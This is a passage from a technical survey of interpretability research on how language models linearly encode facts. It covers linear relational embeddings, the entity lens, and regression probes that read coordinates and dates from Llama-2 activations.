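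These maps recover a lot, but the experiment didn't include the attributes they recover worst. The seven attributes of people were century, city and country of birth, gender, religion, occupation and main language. The researchers had also asked Claude for the names of each person's father, mother and spouse, but the published results don't cover them. The six attributes of companies included the headquarters and the main founder, but not the chief executive. The results for companies are averages over all six.

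Films had the lowest score, and four of their 12 attributes are people: the director, the producer, the screenwriter and the lead actor. This is only weak evidence that names are difficult for trained maps too, because the maps had just 442 films to learn from and the models may not have known some of the answers.

The one-layer model had memorised 99.4% of the facts, so it avoids the problem of missing knowledge. Linear maps from its starting vectors still recovered only 85% of the answers for people and 56% for films. In that experiment, each word was a separate token. When Ravfogel and colleagues instead gave each entity a single token, the maps recovered over 97%.

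This change made a single vector represent the whole subject and required the map to predict the whole answer instead of its first word. Because the two changes came together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. In this small model, though, multi-token names seem to have been a greater obstacle than the number of answers.

Tuning the LRE more carefully is unlikely to make it work for every relation. For national currencies in OLMo, Rohweder and colleagues got the right currency for one of ten countries at $\beta = 3$ and for none at $\beta = 5$ or $10$.

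Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, compared LREs with trained maps on the same two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They studied properties of whole sentences rather than named entities: the language, the tense, whether the sentence expresses an opinion, and whether it is true. For tense, they asked the model to choose between "past", "present" and "future" and recorded the probabilities. They then trained a linear map to predict these probabilities from the activation $s$ that the model produced for the sentence alone:

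$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{e^{w_y \cdot s + b_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{w_{y'} \cdot s + b_{y'}}}$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, with its own weights $w_y$ and constant $b_y$. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the map's probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two are identical. This method needs no labels because the model's own answers are the target.

The trained map matched both models closely on tense and truth. The LRE came close to it only on truth. In two other cases the LRE agreed well with the model, but the answers were heavily skewed towards "False" for Llama on opinions, and towards "Arabic" and "Swahili" for Gemma on languages. Valer and colleagues think the different prompt format that LREs require may have caused this skew, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the LRE. But it shows that an LRE can miss linear structure that a trained map finds.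 No one has tested whether this is also true of fathers and chief executives.

### Scoring by the first token

Evaluations usually count a prediction from the LRE or a trained map as correct if its first token is right, which inflates the score when many answers share a first token. The 968 fathers' names, for example, have only 400 different first tokens.

Matching only the first token is easier than matching a full name, so this leniency cannot explain why fathers score only 0.07. But Hernandez and colleagues also counted GPT-J as right when its first token was right, so some of the 206 fathers counted as correct may be lucky guesses at a common first name.

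Relying on the answer's first token could also make a relation harder to recover. As Rohweder and colleagues point out, the final activation mainly serves to predict the next token and may contain little about the rest of the answer. An LRE for fathers is therefore closer to a map from people to their fathers' first names. A subject representation might encode who the father is without making his first name linearly readable. Using all the tokens of the answer, as Chanin and colleagues did, could test this.

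The LRE's faithfulness of 0.59 for the university relation is no evidence that it recovers which university a person attended. OLMo's own answer began with "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the dataset, so a map that produced "University" for everyone would also agree with OLMo 59% of the time.

Rohweder and colleagues calculated how often different answers in a relation begin with the same token. The overlap exceeded 25% in six of the 47 relations and was highest for a person's mother (61%) and father (58%). Different years also often share a first token in models that split them into digits.

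Scoring errors go in both directions. In the test of countries whose capital is not their largest city, the scoring marked OLMo's "Sao" wrong because the dataset spells "São Paulo" with an accent. It also marked "Delhi" wrong because the recorded answer was "New Delhi", but it accepted "N" alone for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. These errors roughly cancelled out for the unmodified LREs in that test, and comparing full answers would remove them.

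Shared first tokens don't explain the LRE's score of only 0.21 on company headquarters in GPT-J, because all 163 answers have different first tokens in the model's vocabulary. The LRE scored 0.54 on OLMo, which suggests that the difficulty isn't inherent in the relation, although Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ on the same companies that they scored.

### Names with more than one bearer

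The subject representation can also reflect the wrong person or thing before any attribute is read. Rohweder and colleagues found examples with their entity lens, a readout of what a model is ready to produce about an entity when the prompt doesn't specify a relation. For the actor Barry Sobel, the five highest-ranked tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which the researchers connect with Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi.

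The top token for Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, was "whistlebl", apparently because a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. The star "rho01 Cnc" produced "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. In both cases, the last part of the name seems to have determined the result.

These examples don't show how often such confusion occurs, so it is unclear how much it lowers faithfulness. If the full model also confuses the two Sobels, it may give the same wrong answer as the LRE, and a score based only on agreement would count that as a success. Confusion lowers faithfulness when the full model identifies the right person using information from other parts of the prompt or other layers that is missing from the single activation the LRE uses. Rohweder and colleagues recommend checking which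 entity each model associates with a name before testing its attributes.

How often names and answers appear in the training data may also affect how well a linear map recovers an attribute. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* finds higher faithfulness when subjects and objects often occur together. Across 28 relations in OLMo, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46 between faithfulness and the number of training documents that mention both subject and object. The correlation was 0.57 for documents that mention the object and 0.14 for those that mention the subject. They call these results exploratory and did not adjust for the number of measures they tried.

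### Other models and other wordings

Valer and colleagues found that the trained map recovered the language of a sentence much better on Llama than on Gemma. They used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications, to measure how well the map reproduced each model's own top answers. For language, the map scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma, while for tense and truth it scored above 0.90 on both.

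A linear map can also reproduce a model's mistakes. Llama was no better at recognising opinions than a rule that always chooses the most common label, but the map matched Llama's answers with a score of 0.88. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence in this task, so its results provide little evidence about linear encoding.

The best layer depended on the property. In Llama, the map could recover language and tense from early layers, but it recovered opinion and truth best from the middle layers. In the last layers, the map's probabilities often became less accurate, but its top answers changed little. This decline again looks milder than the steep fall in LRE faithfulness for sports.

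The wording of the prompt had a modest effect on Llama and a larger one on Gemma. When the researchers asked in Italian instead of English which language a sentence was in, the map's score fell by 6.7 points on Llama. On Gemma, asking in Italian or Spanish lowered the score by an average of 12.5 points. Replacing "True" and "False" with "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" made little difference for Llama but changed Gemma's results substantially, especially in early layers.

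Differences between models might reflect what they have learned or only how they arrange the same information. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues address this in *All or None* (2024), proving that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same output probabilities have a given linear relation or none do.

A simple case shows why. Let $f(s)$ be the final activation for a subject, and $f(s,q)$ the final activation when the relation's words $q$ follow it. Multiplying all final activations by an invertible matrix $A$ leaves the output probabilities unchanged if the decoder head compensates for it. Any affine relation survives in a new form:

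$$f(s,q) = Wf(s) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Af(s,q) = (AWA^{-1})\,Af(s) + Ab$$

Models with identical outputs can also differ in directions that don't affect the probabilities, so the general theorem needs conditions. The theorem concerns linearity within particular subspaces, such as the direction that separates the output vectors for "yes" and "no", and its guarantee depends on those subspaces.

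The theorem is consistent with the differences between Llama and Gemma, because the two models have different output probabilities. It also concerns final-layer activations, whereas LREs are usually applied to a name's activations in earlier layers. Two networks could give identical answers about everyone's father while only one of them encodes the fathers linearly at layer 8.

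## What a relation's linear map has picked up

High faithfulness doesn't show what an LRE has captured. An LRE that names the right capital for most countries may have captured the relation "capital of" or something broader, such as "a city in this country", or it may only bring out what the model most readily associates with the country's name.

### One relation's map on another relation's subjects

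In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They arranged the scores in a square table, where the entry in row $j$ and column $l$ is the accuracy of relation $j$'s map on relation $l$'s subjects. They also call this accuracy faithfulness, but they compare the map's output with the true answer instead of the model's own answer.

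For GPT-J and the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, the high scores are mostly on the diagonal of the table, as they would be if each map were specific to its relation. However, several scores off the diagonal exceed 0.7. The three maps for the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait are practically interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65 in every combination. The occupation map did better on character traits than the trait map did. These scores are better evidence that the maps are alike than that they decode gender well, because the only answers are "man" and "woman", and always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5.

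Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations, many chosen to overlap. The table now contained blocks of relations whose maps worked on one another's subjects. In one block, the answers were countries and the subjects included landmarks and languages. Another block consisted of antonyms. Scores were zero between blocks with no property in common. Llama 3.1 8B and the larger GPT-NeoX 20B showed similar blocks. The researchers conclude that an LRE mostly extracts a coarse property, such as "country of X", whatever kind of thing X is.

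Some of the blocks have a less interesting explanation. The map from computer chips to their manufacturers also worked for theorems and the mathematicians they are named after, probably because the answer is often part of the subject's name, so the map can copy it. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives for a similar reason, since many of them begin with the same token as the adjective.

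The blocks also don't always follow human categories. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of actors, athletes and other people. None of the maps for relations about age worked on the subjects of the other age relations, although the researchers had expected these relations to form a block.

### Compressing a collection of maps

If many maps are nearly interchangeable, storing each one separately is wasteful. An LRE matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. Stacked on top of each other, they form a three-dimensional array, or order-3 tensor. Christ and colleagues replaced this array with a tensor network, a few much smaller arrays that produce any of the matrices when multiplied together. In their simplest version, the matrix for relation $R$ is

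$$W_R = P_o\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_k(R)\,T_k\right)P_s^{\top}$$

The matrix $P_s^{\top}$ condenses the subject representation to a short vector, and $P_o$ expands the result to full length again. Between them are $m$ small matrices $T_k$, which all relations share. The relation affects only the weights $c_k(R)$, which the network computes from a vector for the relation itself. Every map is therefore a different mixture of the same $m$ ingredients. (Appending a constant 1 to each subject vector makes the map affine.)

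One of the combinations they tried condenses the subject and the output to 100 numbers each and uses eight shared matrices. It has

$$4096 \cdot (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 \cdot 8 \cdot 100 = 931{,}968$$

parameters, less than one eight-hundredth of the original number.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more accurate than the 47 full-size LREs, which averaged 0.41. But the comparison favours the networks, because they learned from the correct answers for many subjects, while each LRE used eight examples. On subjects left out of training, the networks averaged 0.42 across the 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. They did worse than that rule on 22 relations.

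Overlap between relations explains only part of the compression. The original 47 relations have little in common, but the shared network still needed fewer parameters than separately trained maps that were each restricted to a few directions. It is unclear what else the maps share.

A stricter test is whether a network can produce a map for a relation it was not trained on. Christ and colleagues held out 20 of the 79 relations. The network's maps did better than always guessing the most common answer on 15 of them, and better than the ordinary LRE on 12. The maps worked only where training had included a relation so similar that its map would have done just as well. So the network could match a new relation to a property it had already learned, but it could not construct a map for a new property.

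It did far better on arithmetic. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", it produced maps for unseen operations that were right 96% of the time on average. An operation such as "plus 7" falls between similar operations, which presumably makes its mixture of components easy to infer. Relations between people, places and things may not be arranged so regularly, or 79 of them may be too few for it to learn the pattern.

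### Reading an entity without a relation

Rohweder and colleagues looked for the explanation in the subject representation instead of the map. They asked how well one can predict an LRE's faithfulness without using the relation at all. Their entity lens adapts the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which averages Jacobians over a wide range of text. The entity lens averages them over entities of one type, such as countries, in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", where the braces stand for the name. For an entity $e$ with representation $s_e$, the plain and contrastive versions are

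$$\text{mean}_i\,[J_i s_e] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{mean}_i\,[J_i(s_e - s_i)]$$

where $s_i$ is the representation of reference entity $i$ and $J_i$ is the Jacobian there. Neither version has an anchor, so neither needs $\beta$.

The decoder head turns the result into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The researchers then looked up the rank of the answer the model gives when a normal prompt asks for the relation. In OLMo 3 7B, the median rank was about 7 for a country's capital, 5,000 for a person's father and 32,000 for a company's chief executive. Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens's score, which is higher when the answer ranks nearer the top, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. When the researchers left out one type of subject at a time, the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80.

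They attribute this to salience, arguing that an LRE works to the extent that the subject already evokes the answer before any relation appears in the prompt.

To check this without the lens, they had OLMo write freely about each subject and counted how often the correct answer appeared. The country appeared for 96% of cities, but the father for only 11% of people. Across 14 relations, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens placed the correct answer in its top five. One can also calculate a correlation of about 0.7 between the rate and LRE faithfulness itself from the published scores. Capitals are an exception, because OLMo mentioned the capital for only 29% of countries, but the LRE for capitals is among the most faithful.

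In the six other models, the correlation between the lens score and faithfulness was lower:

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Plain entity lens | Decoder head alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
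| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The last column comes from applying the decoder head directly to the subject representation, with no Jacobian. This cruder readout also ignores the relation, and in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J it predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. These results support the idea that a readout can predict faithfulness without using the relation, but they don't show that this particular lens is needed.

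The result also depends on details of the method. With the original prompt, the correlation in Qwen3 8B was 0.34. Putting a line break before the name raised it to 0.66, because the name was then no longer the first token, for which the model produces unusually large activations. The prompt "Facts about {}:" gave 0.67 and "{} is" gave 0.24. In OLMo, the error in tokenizing years affects only two of the 28 relations, but leaving it uncorrected would have lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

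The contrastive lens's results depend on the choice of reference entities, because its subtraction removes whatever the subject shares with them. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of the token "French" was 47 when none of the eight reference people spoke French and 665 when all of them did. The plain lens ranked it between 55 and 82 in every case.

If salience determines what an LRE can recover, it should also explain differences within a relation. The LRE for instruments, for example, should do best on musicians whose instrument the lens ranks highly. Rohweder and colleagues compared how highly the LRE and the lens ranked the answer for each subject, and found a median correlation across relations of only 0.24. The correlation was about zero for instruments and −0.39 for occupations. They blame ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens, which is plausible for some relations, but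 they have not yet shown that the expected pattern appears once those problems are fixed.

The amount of text about a fact is another possible explanation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.82 in OLMo 7B, an earlier model of the same family, between edit success and how often a relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training data. Edit success is the share of edits to a subject representation that make the model output the chosen new object. The two explanations are compatible, since frequent pairing could be what makes an answer salient. Rohweder and colleagues adjusted the lens correlation for how readily OLMo produces each answer token in general, which made little difference, but not for how often subject and object appear together.

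### Few answers and unique answers

Object cardinality, the mean number of subjects per answer, distorts the relationship between salience and faithfulness. It is 189 for the continents of landmarks, because 947 landmarks share five answers, and 1 when every subject has its own answer. Across the 28 relations, it correlates only weakly with faithfulness (0.36) and hardly at all with the lens score (0.09). But the higher it is, the more an LRE's faithfulness tends to exceed what the lens score predicts (a correlation of 0.60).

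An LRE can succeed by elimination when there are few possible answers, because the anchor already favours words of the right kind and the subject only has to decide between them. The LRE for continents scored 0.92, about 0.24 more than predicted from its lens score, although landmarks do not strongly evoke their continents. The LRE for the gender of given names exceeded its prediction by more, 0.29, but its faithfulness was only 0.53, which is poor with two possible answers.

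Universities also scored 0.26 more than predicted, though few people in the dataset share one. There the cause is the shared first token "University".

Valer and colleagues propose a check for the extreme case, in which a model gives the same probabilities for every input and a constant is enough to reproduce them. If $p$ stands for the model's probabilities on one input and a bar for the average over inputs, their score is

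$$1 - H(\bar{p}) + \overline{H(p)}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the probability is spread over the answers, from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if the probabilities never change, and 0 if the model is always certain and gives each answer equally often. The score is less useful for lopsided data. A model that is always certain, but gives one of two answers 74% of the time, scores only 0.17, so researchers still need to compare a map with always giving the most common answer.

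The relations for fathers, mothers and chief executives are at the other extreme, scoring 0.26 to 0.38 lower than the lens predicts. They have hundreds of answers, nearly all unique, so elimination doesn't help. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that this difficulty keeps faithfulness near its minimum whatever the representation contains.

Unique answers alone cannot be the reason, because the LRE for capitals succeeded. The LRE for singers' bands scored 0.86, even though every singer in the dataset has a different band. Both relations have far fewer answers in total, and their subjects are more strongly associated with the answers.

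### Exchanging the parts of two maps

An LRE adds two vectors, the anchor and a subject term, $\beta W s$, which depends on the subject. To find out which of them carries the relation, Rohweder and colleagues combined the anchor of one relation with the subject term of another, using OLMo and $\beta = 3$. For example,

$$b_{\text{capital}} + 3\,W_{\text{largest city}}\,s$$

could produce Ankara or Istanbul for Turkey. They used the 22 countries from their larger test of capitals, where the capital and the largest city differ, so that each answer fits only one of the relations. They also exchanged subject terms between the sport and the playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were right for the relation that supplied the anchor.

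| Anchor | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Plain entity lens as subject term | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

Combining the capital anchor with the subject term for largest cities produced 12 capitals, as many as with its own subject term, and 11 of them were the same in both cases. The anchor alone produced none. The anchor therefore seems to make the answer a capital, while the subject term seems to determine which country's capital it is.

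The division is less clean in the other direction, since the anchor for largest cities lost four of its 12 answers when combined with the capital term. A subject term computed with a currency prompt yielded only six capitals and five largest cities. The matrix $W$ therefore depends partly on the relation, or at least on whether the prompt asks for a city.

The entity lens could also replace the subject term, almost perfectly for sports but less well for cities. A different entity's lens readout did no better than the anchor alone, which confirms that the readout contributes information about the particular subject. For athletes, the anchor alone gets six or seven answers right because there are few possible answers, so the country results are more informative.

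In the main test, the anchor for each subject came from the other test subjects, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 anchors estimated from countries and athletes outside the test. The capital anchor now produced an average of 10.7 capitals with its own subject term and 9.7 with the term for largest cities, so the main result held. The entity lens was much less stable, giving between 7 and 20 correct answers for playing positions depending on the anchor. The evidence is still limited to one model and two pairs of relations, and the researchers had chosen $\beta = 3$ after looking at the same athletes and seven of the same countries.

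### Property or salience

Both papers imply that the matrix in a successful LRE is less specific to its relation than the name suggests, but they disagree about what distinguishes successful maps. Christ and colleagues attribute the pattern to the maps themselves, which fall into groups by property. Rohweder and colleagues argue that the differences in faithfulness mostly reflect what the model associates with the subjects.

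The recombination test may explain part of the disagreement. Christ and colleagues always transferred a whole map, including its constant part, the anchor. A map for colours would fail on landmarks even if its matrix preserved their countries, because its anchor shifts the output towards colour words. The zeros between their blocks therefore don't show that the matrices extract different properties. Testing that would require exchanging matrices and anchors separately across all 79 relations.

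The method can also make two relations look more alike than they are. In the original dataset, the relations for capitals and largest cities share 18 countries, and in nine of them the capital is the largest city. A map that perfectly captured "capital of" would therefore give the correct largest city for half of these countries. Where the capital and largest city differ, the LREs can often distinguish the two cities, so they contain more than a general "city in this country" property. In the recombination test, most of that extra information came from the anchor.

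Both views could be consistent with the mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues describe, in which an MLP selects one of the attributes stored in the subject vector. To test this mechanism, they froze a trained one-layer model, invented new facts, and calculated subject vectors that would encode them in the same linear format. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the questions about these facts, so it had learned a general way to select attributes and not just a list of facts.

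OLMo's LREs do not separate attributes completely. In the theoretical version of this mechanism, each relation's matrix discards all the other attributes, but OLMo's matrix for largest cities keeps the information needed to name the capital. The evidence for this mechanism in large models is only correlational, as it is for the entity lens. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an LRE's faithfulness does not show that the LRE relies on the same information as the lens.

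The father and mother relations would be the best test of whether the anchor specifies the relation. They share 748 subjects in the dataset, and the answers to both are people's names, so an anchor that specified only the kind of answer could not distinguish them. But the LREs for both fail so often that there would be almost no correct answers for an exchange to preserve.

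## Reading coordinates and dates with regression probes

An LRE ranks tokens, so it is better suited to predicting an instrument or a capital than a latitude. Even for birth years, the correct first token often identified only the decade. Researchers can instead fit a regression probe, a linear map from activations directly to a number, using names whose coordinates or dates they already know. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used such probes to place cities on a map and historical figures on a timeline.

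### Fitting the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and stored the activation at its last token, at every layer. For one layer, the activations of all the names form a matrix $A$ with one row per name. A second matrix $Y$ contains the known answers, with one column for a year or two columns for latitude and longitude. Ridge regression then finds the weights

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

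The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalizes large weights, and the number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both matrices are centred, meaning each column averages zero. Adding the average answer back afterwards makes the probe an affine map.

With one activation entry $z_j$ per place and one latitude $y_j$, the solution is a single slope:

$$w = \frac{\sum_j z_j y_j}{\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda}$$

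Suppose three places have activations −1, 0 and 1 and centred latitudes −20, 0 and 20. The products of activation and latitude sum to 20 + 0 + 20 = 40, and the squared activations sum to 2. Without a penalty, the slope is 40/2 = 20, which fits all three places exactly. With $\lambda = 2$, the slope is 40/(2 + 2) = 10, and the predictions shrink to −10, 0 and 10.

The penalty makes the fit worse on these three places, but it can improve predictions for new ones. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why by considering a direction in the activations that has no real connection with the attribute. In a finite sample of $n$ names, it will still correlate slightly with the attribute by chance. Without a penalty, its weight has a typical size of

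$$\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_v\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the attribute and $\sigma_v$ that of the activations along the direction. The less the activations vary along a direction, the larger its meaningless weight becomes. A ridge penalty reduces these weights most, because $\lambda$ matters most where the squared activations add up to little.

An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe has enough weights to fit chance correlations. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes at layer 8 to the birth years of 8,000 people. Without a penalty, the probe accounted for 93% of the variance in the birth years of those same people, compared with 75% for a probe with $\lambda = 10{,}000$. The higher figure doesn't show that the unpenalized probe is better, because a regression on random numbers with 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples would account for about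 half of the variance.

A probe therefore has to be judged on names it was not fitted to. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training name from a probe fitted to all the others. They then scored the final probe on a separate test set:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average answer. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

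### Six datasets of places and events

The researchers built three datasets of places and three of dates. The table gives their sizes and the $R^2$ of probes at 60% of the depth of the smallest and largest Llama-2 models. The last column gives the $R^2$ of a nonlinear probe.

| Dataset | Names | Predicted attribute | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
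| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The world places include cities, lakes and buildings whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 people from each decade. The artworks date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020.

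Gurnee and Tegmark tried to keep information about the test names out of the training set. They put all works by the same creator on the same side of the split, and did the same with buildings in the same New York complex. They also removed duplicate names, such as "Washington County", which 31 counties in the United States share.

Some of the text still contains clues to the location or date. About a quarter of the world places originally had a state or province after the name, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state. But the model has already processed "Iowa" when it reaches "County", so the activation there can include information about the state. Titles of artworks likewise came with the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It", which narrows down the date. The data also includes far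 more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country, and they warn that such imbalances could affect the probes.

### Layers, model size and nonlinear probes

In every dataset, $R^2$ rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The rise fits Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment. Unlike the LRE's faithfulness for sports, the probes' accuracy did not collapse in the later layers.

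Larger models generally did better. The tests covered Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion. Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to Llama-2 being trained on more data, about 2 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two families differ in other ways.

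New York was the hardest dataset for every model, probably because few texts mention its individual schools, bridges and housing projects. It also had the largest relative gain from model size.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reproduced the original results for world places and death years on Llama-2-7B. He used the same split of names into training and test sets, but chose the layer by validation within the training set instead of fixing it at 60% depth. This selected layer 24 of 32 for both attributes, a similar depth to the best layers for Ravfogel and colleagues' trained maps. He also recovered a good part of the same information from static word embeddings.

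Gurnee and Tegmark fitted nonlinear probes, small MLPs with 256 hidden units, to test whether a linear map misses anything. Across the three Llama-2 models and six datasets, the largest improvement in $R^2$ was 0.02, and in many cases the MLP did worse. For headlines in the 7B model, its $R^2$ was 0.467, compared with 0.564 for the linear probe. Such an MLP can closely imitate a linear map, so a much lower score suggests overfitting or poor training rather than an absence of nonlinear structure. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a linear map recovers about as much as this MLP could.

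*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports a larger advantage for nonlinear probes. A linear probe could recover the absolute coordinates of places from the hidden states, but an MLP was more accurate. The gap was most significant when the probes predicted the distance between two places from both of their activations, where the linear probe had an $R^2$ of only 0.20. A linear probe can do poorly on distances even if the coordinates are encoded perfectly linearly. For example, the distance between two places at positions $a$ and $b$ along a road is $|a-b|$, and no linear function of $a$ and $b$ equals that for every pair.

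### Text before the name

Gurnee and Tegmark also repeated the tests with other text before each name. Asking a direct question, such as a request for the latitude and longitude, made little or no difference. The same was true of a hint that a place was in the United States or New York, which should have helped with ambiguous names such as "City Hall". The model therefore seems to represent location and date without being asked about them.

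Putting ten random tokens before the name considerably lowered the probes' accuracy, which surprised the researchers. Writing names entirely in capitals also lowered it, though less. Capitals change how a name divides into tokens, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that this interferes with combining the tokens into one entity. They offer no comparable explanation for the random tokens. The results show at least that unrelated text before a name can affect the information at the name's last token.

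Adding a full stop to the end of each headline improved the results. The last word of a headline may have little to do with its date, but the activation at the full stop can combine information from the whole headline.

### Probes with fewer dimensions

A probe on the 70B model has 8,192 weights for each number it predicts, enough to memorise many details of the training set. To limit this, the researchers reduced the activations to their largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Finding these components requires no coordinates or dates. The resulting probes had 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights.

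With more components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster than $R^2$. Rank correlation only measures whether the predictions are in the right order. Suppose three people died in the years 0, 1800 and 1900, and their activations along one direction are 0, 1 and 2. The activations are in the same order as the years, so the rank correlation is 1. But the best straight line predicts the years 283, 1233 and 2183, with an $R^2$ of 0.79.

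Gurnee and Tegmark see the gap as evidence that a few prominent directions already arrange places and events in roughly the right order, but that the probe needs more directions to predict degrees or years. The first few components mainly separated types of entity, such as cities from lakes, which helps explain why a few were not enough.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses even fewer dimensions, fitting probes with only one or two components to birth years and populations in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. It uses partial least squares, which chooses directions by the covariance between the activations along them and the attribute. Ridge regression approaches the same choice when the penalty $\lambda$ is very large, as the formula from Emneby and colleagues implies. In the one-dimensional solution, a very large $\lambda$ outweighs the squared activations in the denominator, so the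 weight on each direction becomes proportional to its covariance with the attribute.

### What a high score means on a map or timeline

An $R^2$ of 0.91 still leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.91} = 0.3$ standard deviations, which can be a long distance on a world map. The score also depends on how spread out the places are. A probe that is wrong by 5 kilometres would be nearly perfect for the whole world but poor for New York, where 5 kilometres can separate two boroughs. New York's $R^2$ is low, but its errors in kilometres could still be much smaller than those on the world map.

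The same applies to time. If the historical figures' deaths were spread evenly over 3,000 years, their standard deviation would be 866 years, and an $R^2$ of 0.835 would mean a typical error of about 350 years. The true error is probably smaller, since the dataset cannot contain 350 people from every decade and presumably has fewer from early ones. But the score alone does not show that the activations encode precise years.

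*Concept Incongruence* (2025), which studies how models role-playing a dead person handle dates after that person's death, provides a test on a finer scale. Its probes on Llama recovered the broad order of events, but within five-year periods the rank correlation fell below 0.3. In a separate test on 233 people, each probe classified whether someone was alive a given number of years before or after their death. The test covered 60 such intervals, up to 30 years on either side, and the probes found no linear boundary between the living and the dead. The two studies are compatible if Llama's activations encode an era rather than an exact year.

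Gurnee and Tegmark point out that an error of 500 kilometres matters much more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, where there may be few other places within that distance. They therefore also calculated a proximity error, the share of entities that the probe places closer to the target's true location than it places the target itself.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 places, and the probe's predictions for 71 of them are closer to the real Fenway Park than its prediction for Fenway Park is. The proximity error is then 0.071. Perfect predictions give 0, and random ones give 0.5 on average. The next table shows the average proximity errors for Llama-2-70B alongside the $R^2$ values.

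| Dataset | $R^2$ | Proximity error |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.071 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.121 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.262 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 |

These averages give every country, state, borough, century, decade or year equal weight, so a country with a few places counts as much as one with thousands. With countries weighted equally, the proximity error for the world was 0.071 for both the 7B and the 70B model, although the larger model had the higher $R^2$. Averaging over types of place instead, and leaving out the most common type, gave an error of 0.113.

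Proximity error also has weaknesses. It is stricter where the dataset contains many places, and a dataset from English Wikipedia contains many in English-speaking countries. A useless probe can also get a perfect score. If a probe predicted the same point for every place, no other prediction would be closer to the target than the target's own, so the proximity error would be 0. The $R^2$ of such a probe would be at most 0, so it is best to use the two measures together.

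### Latitude and longitude or a globe

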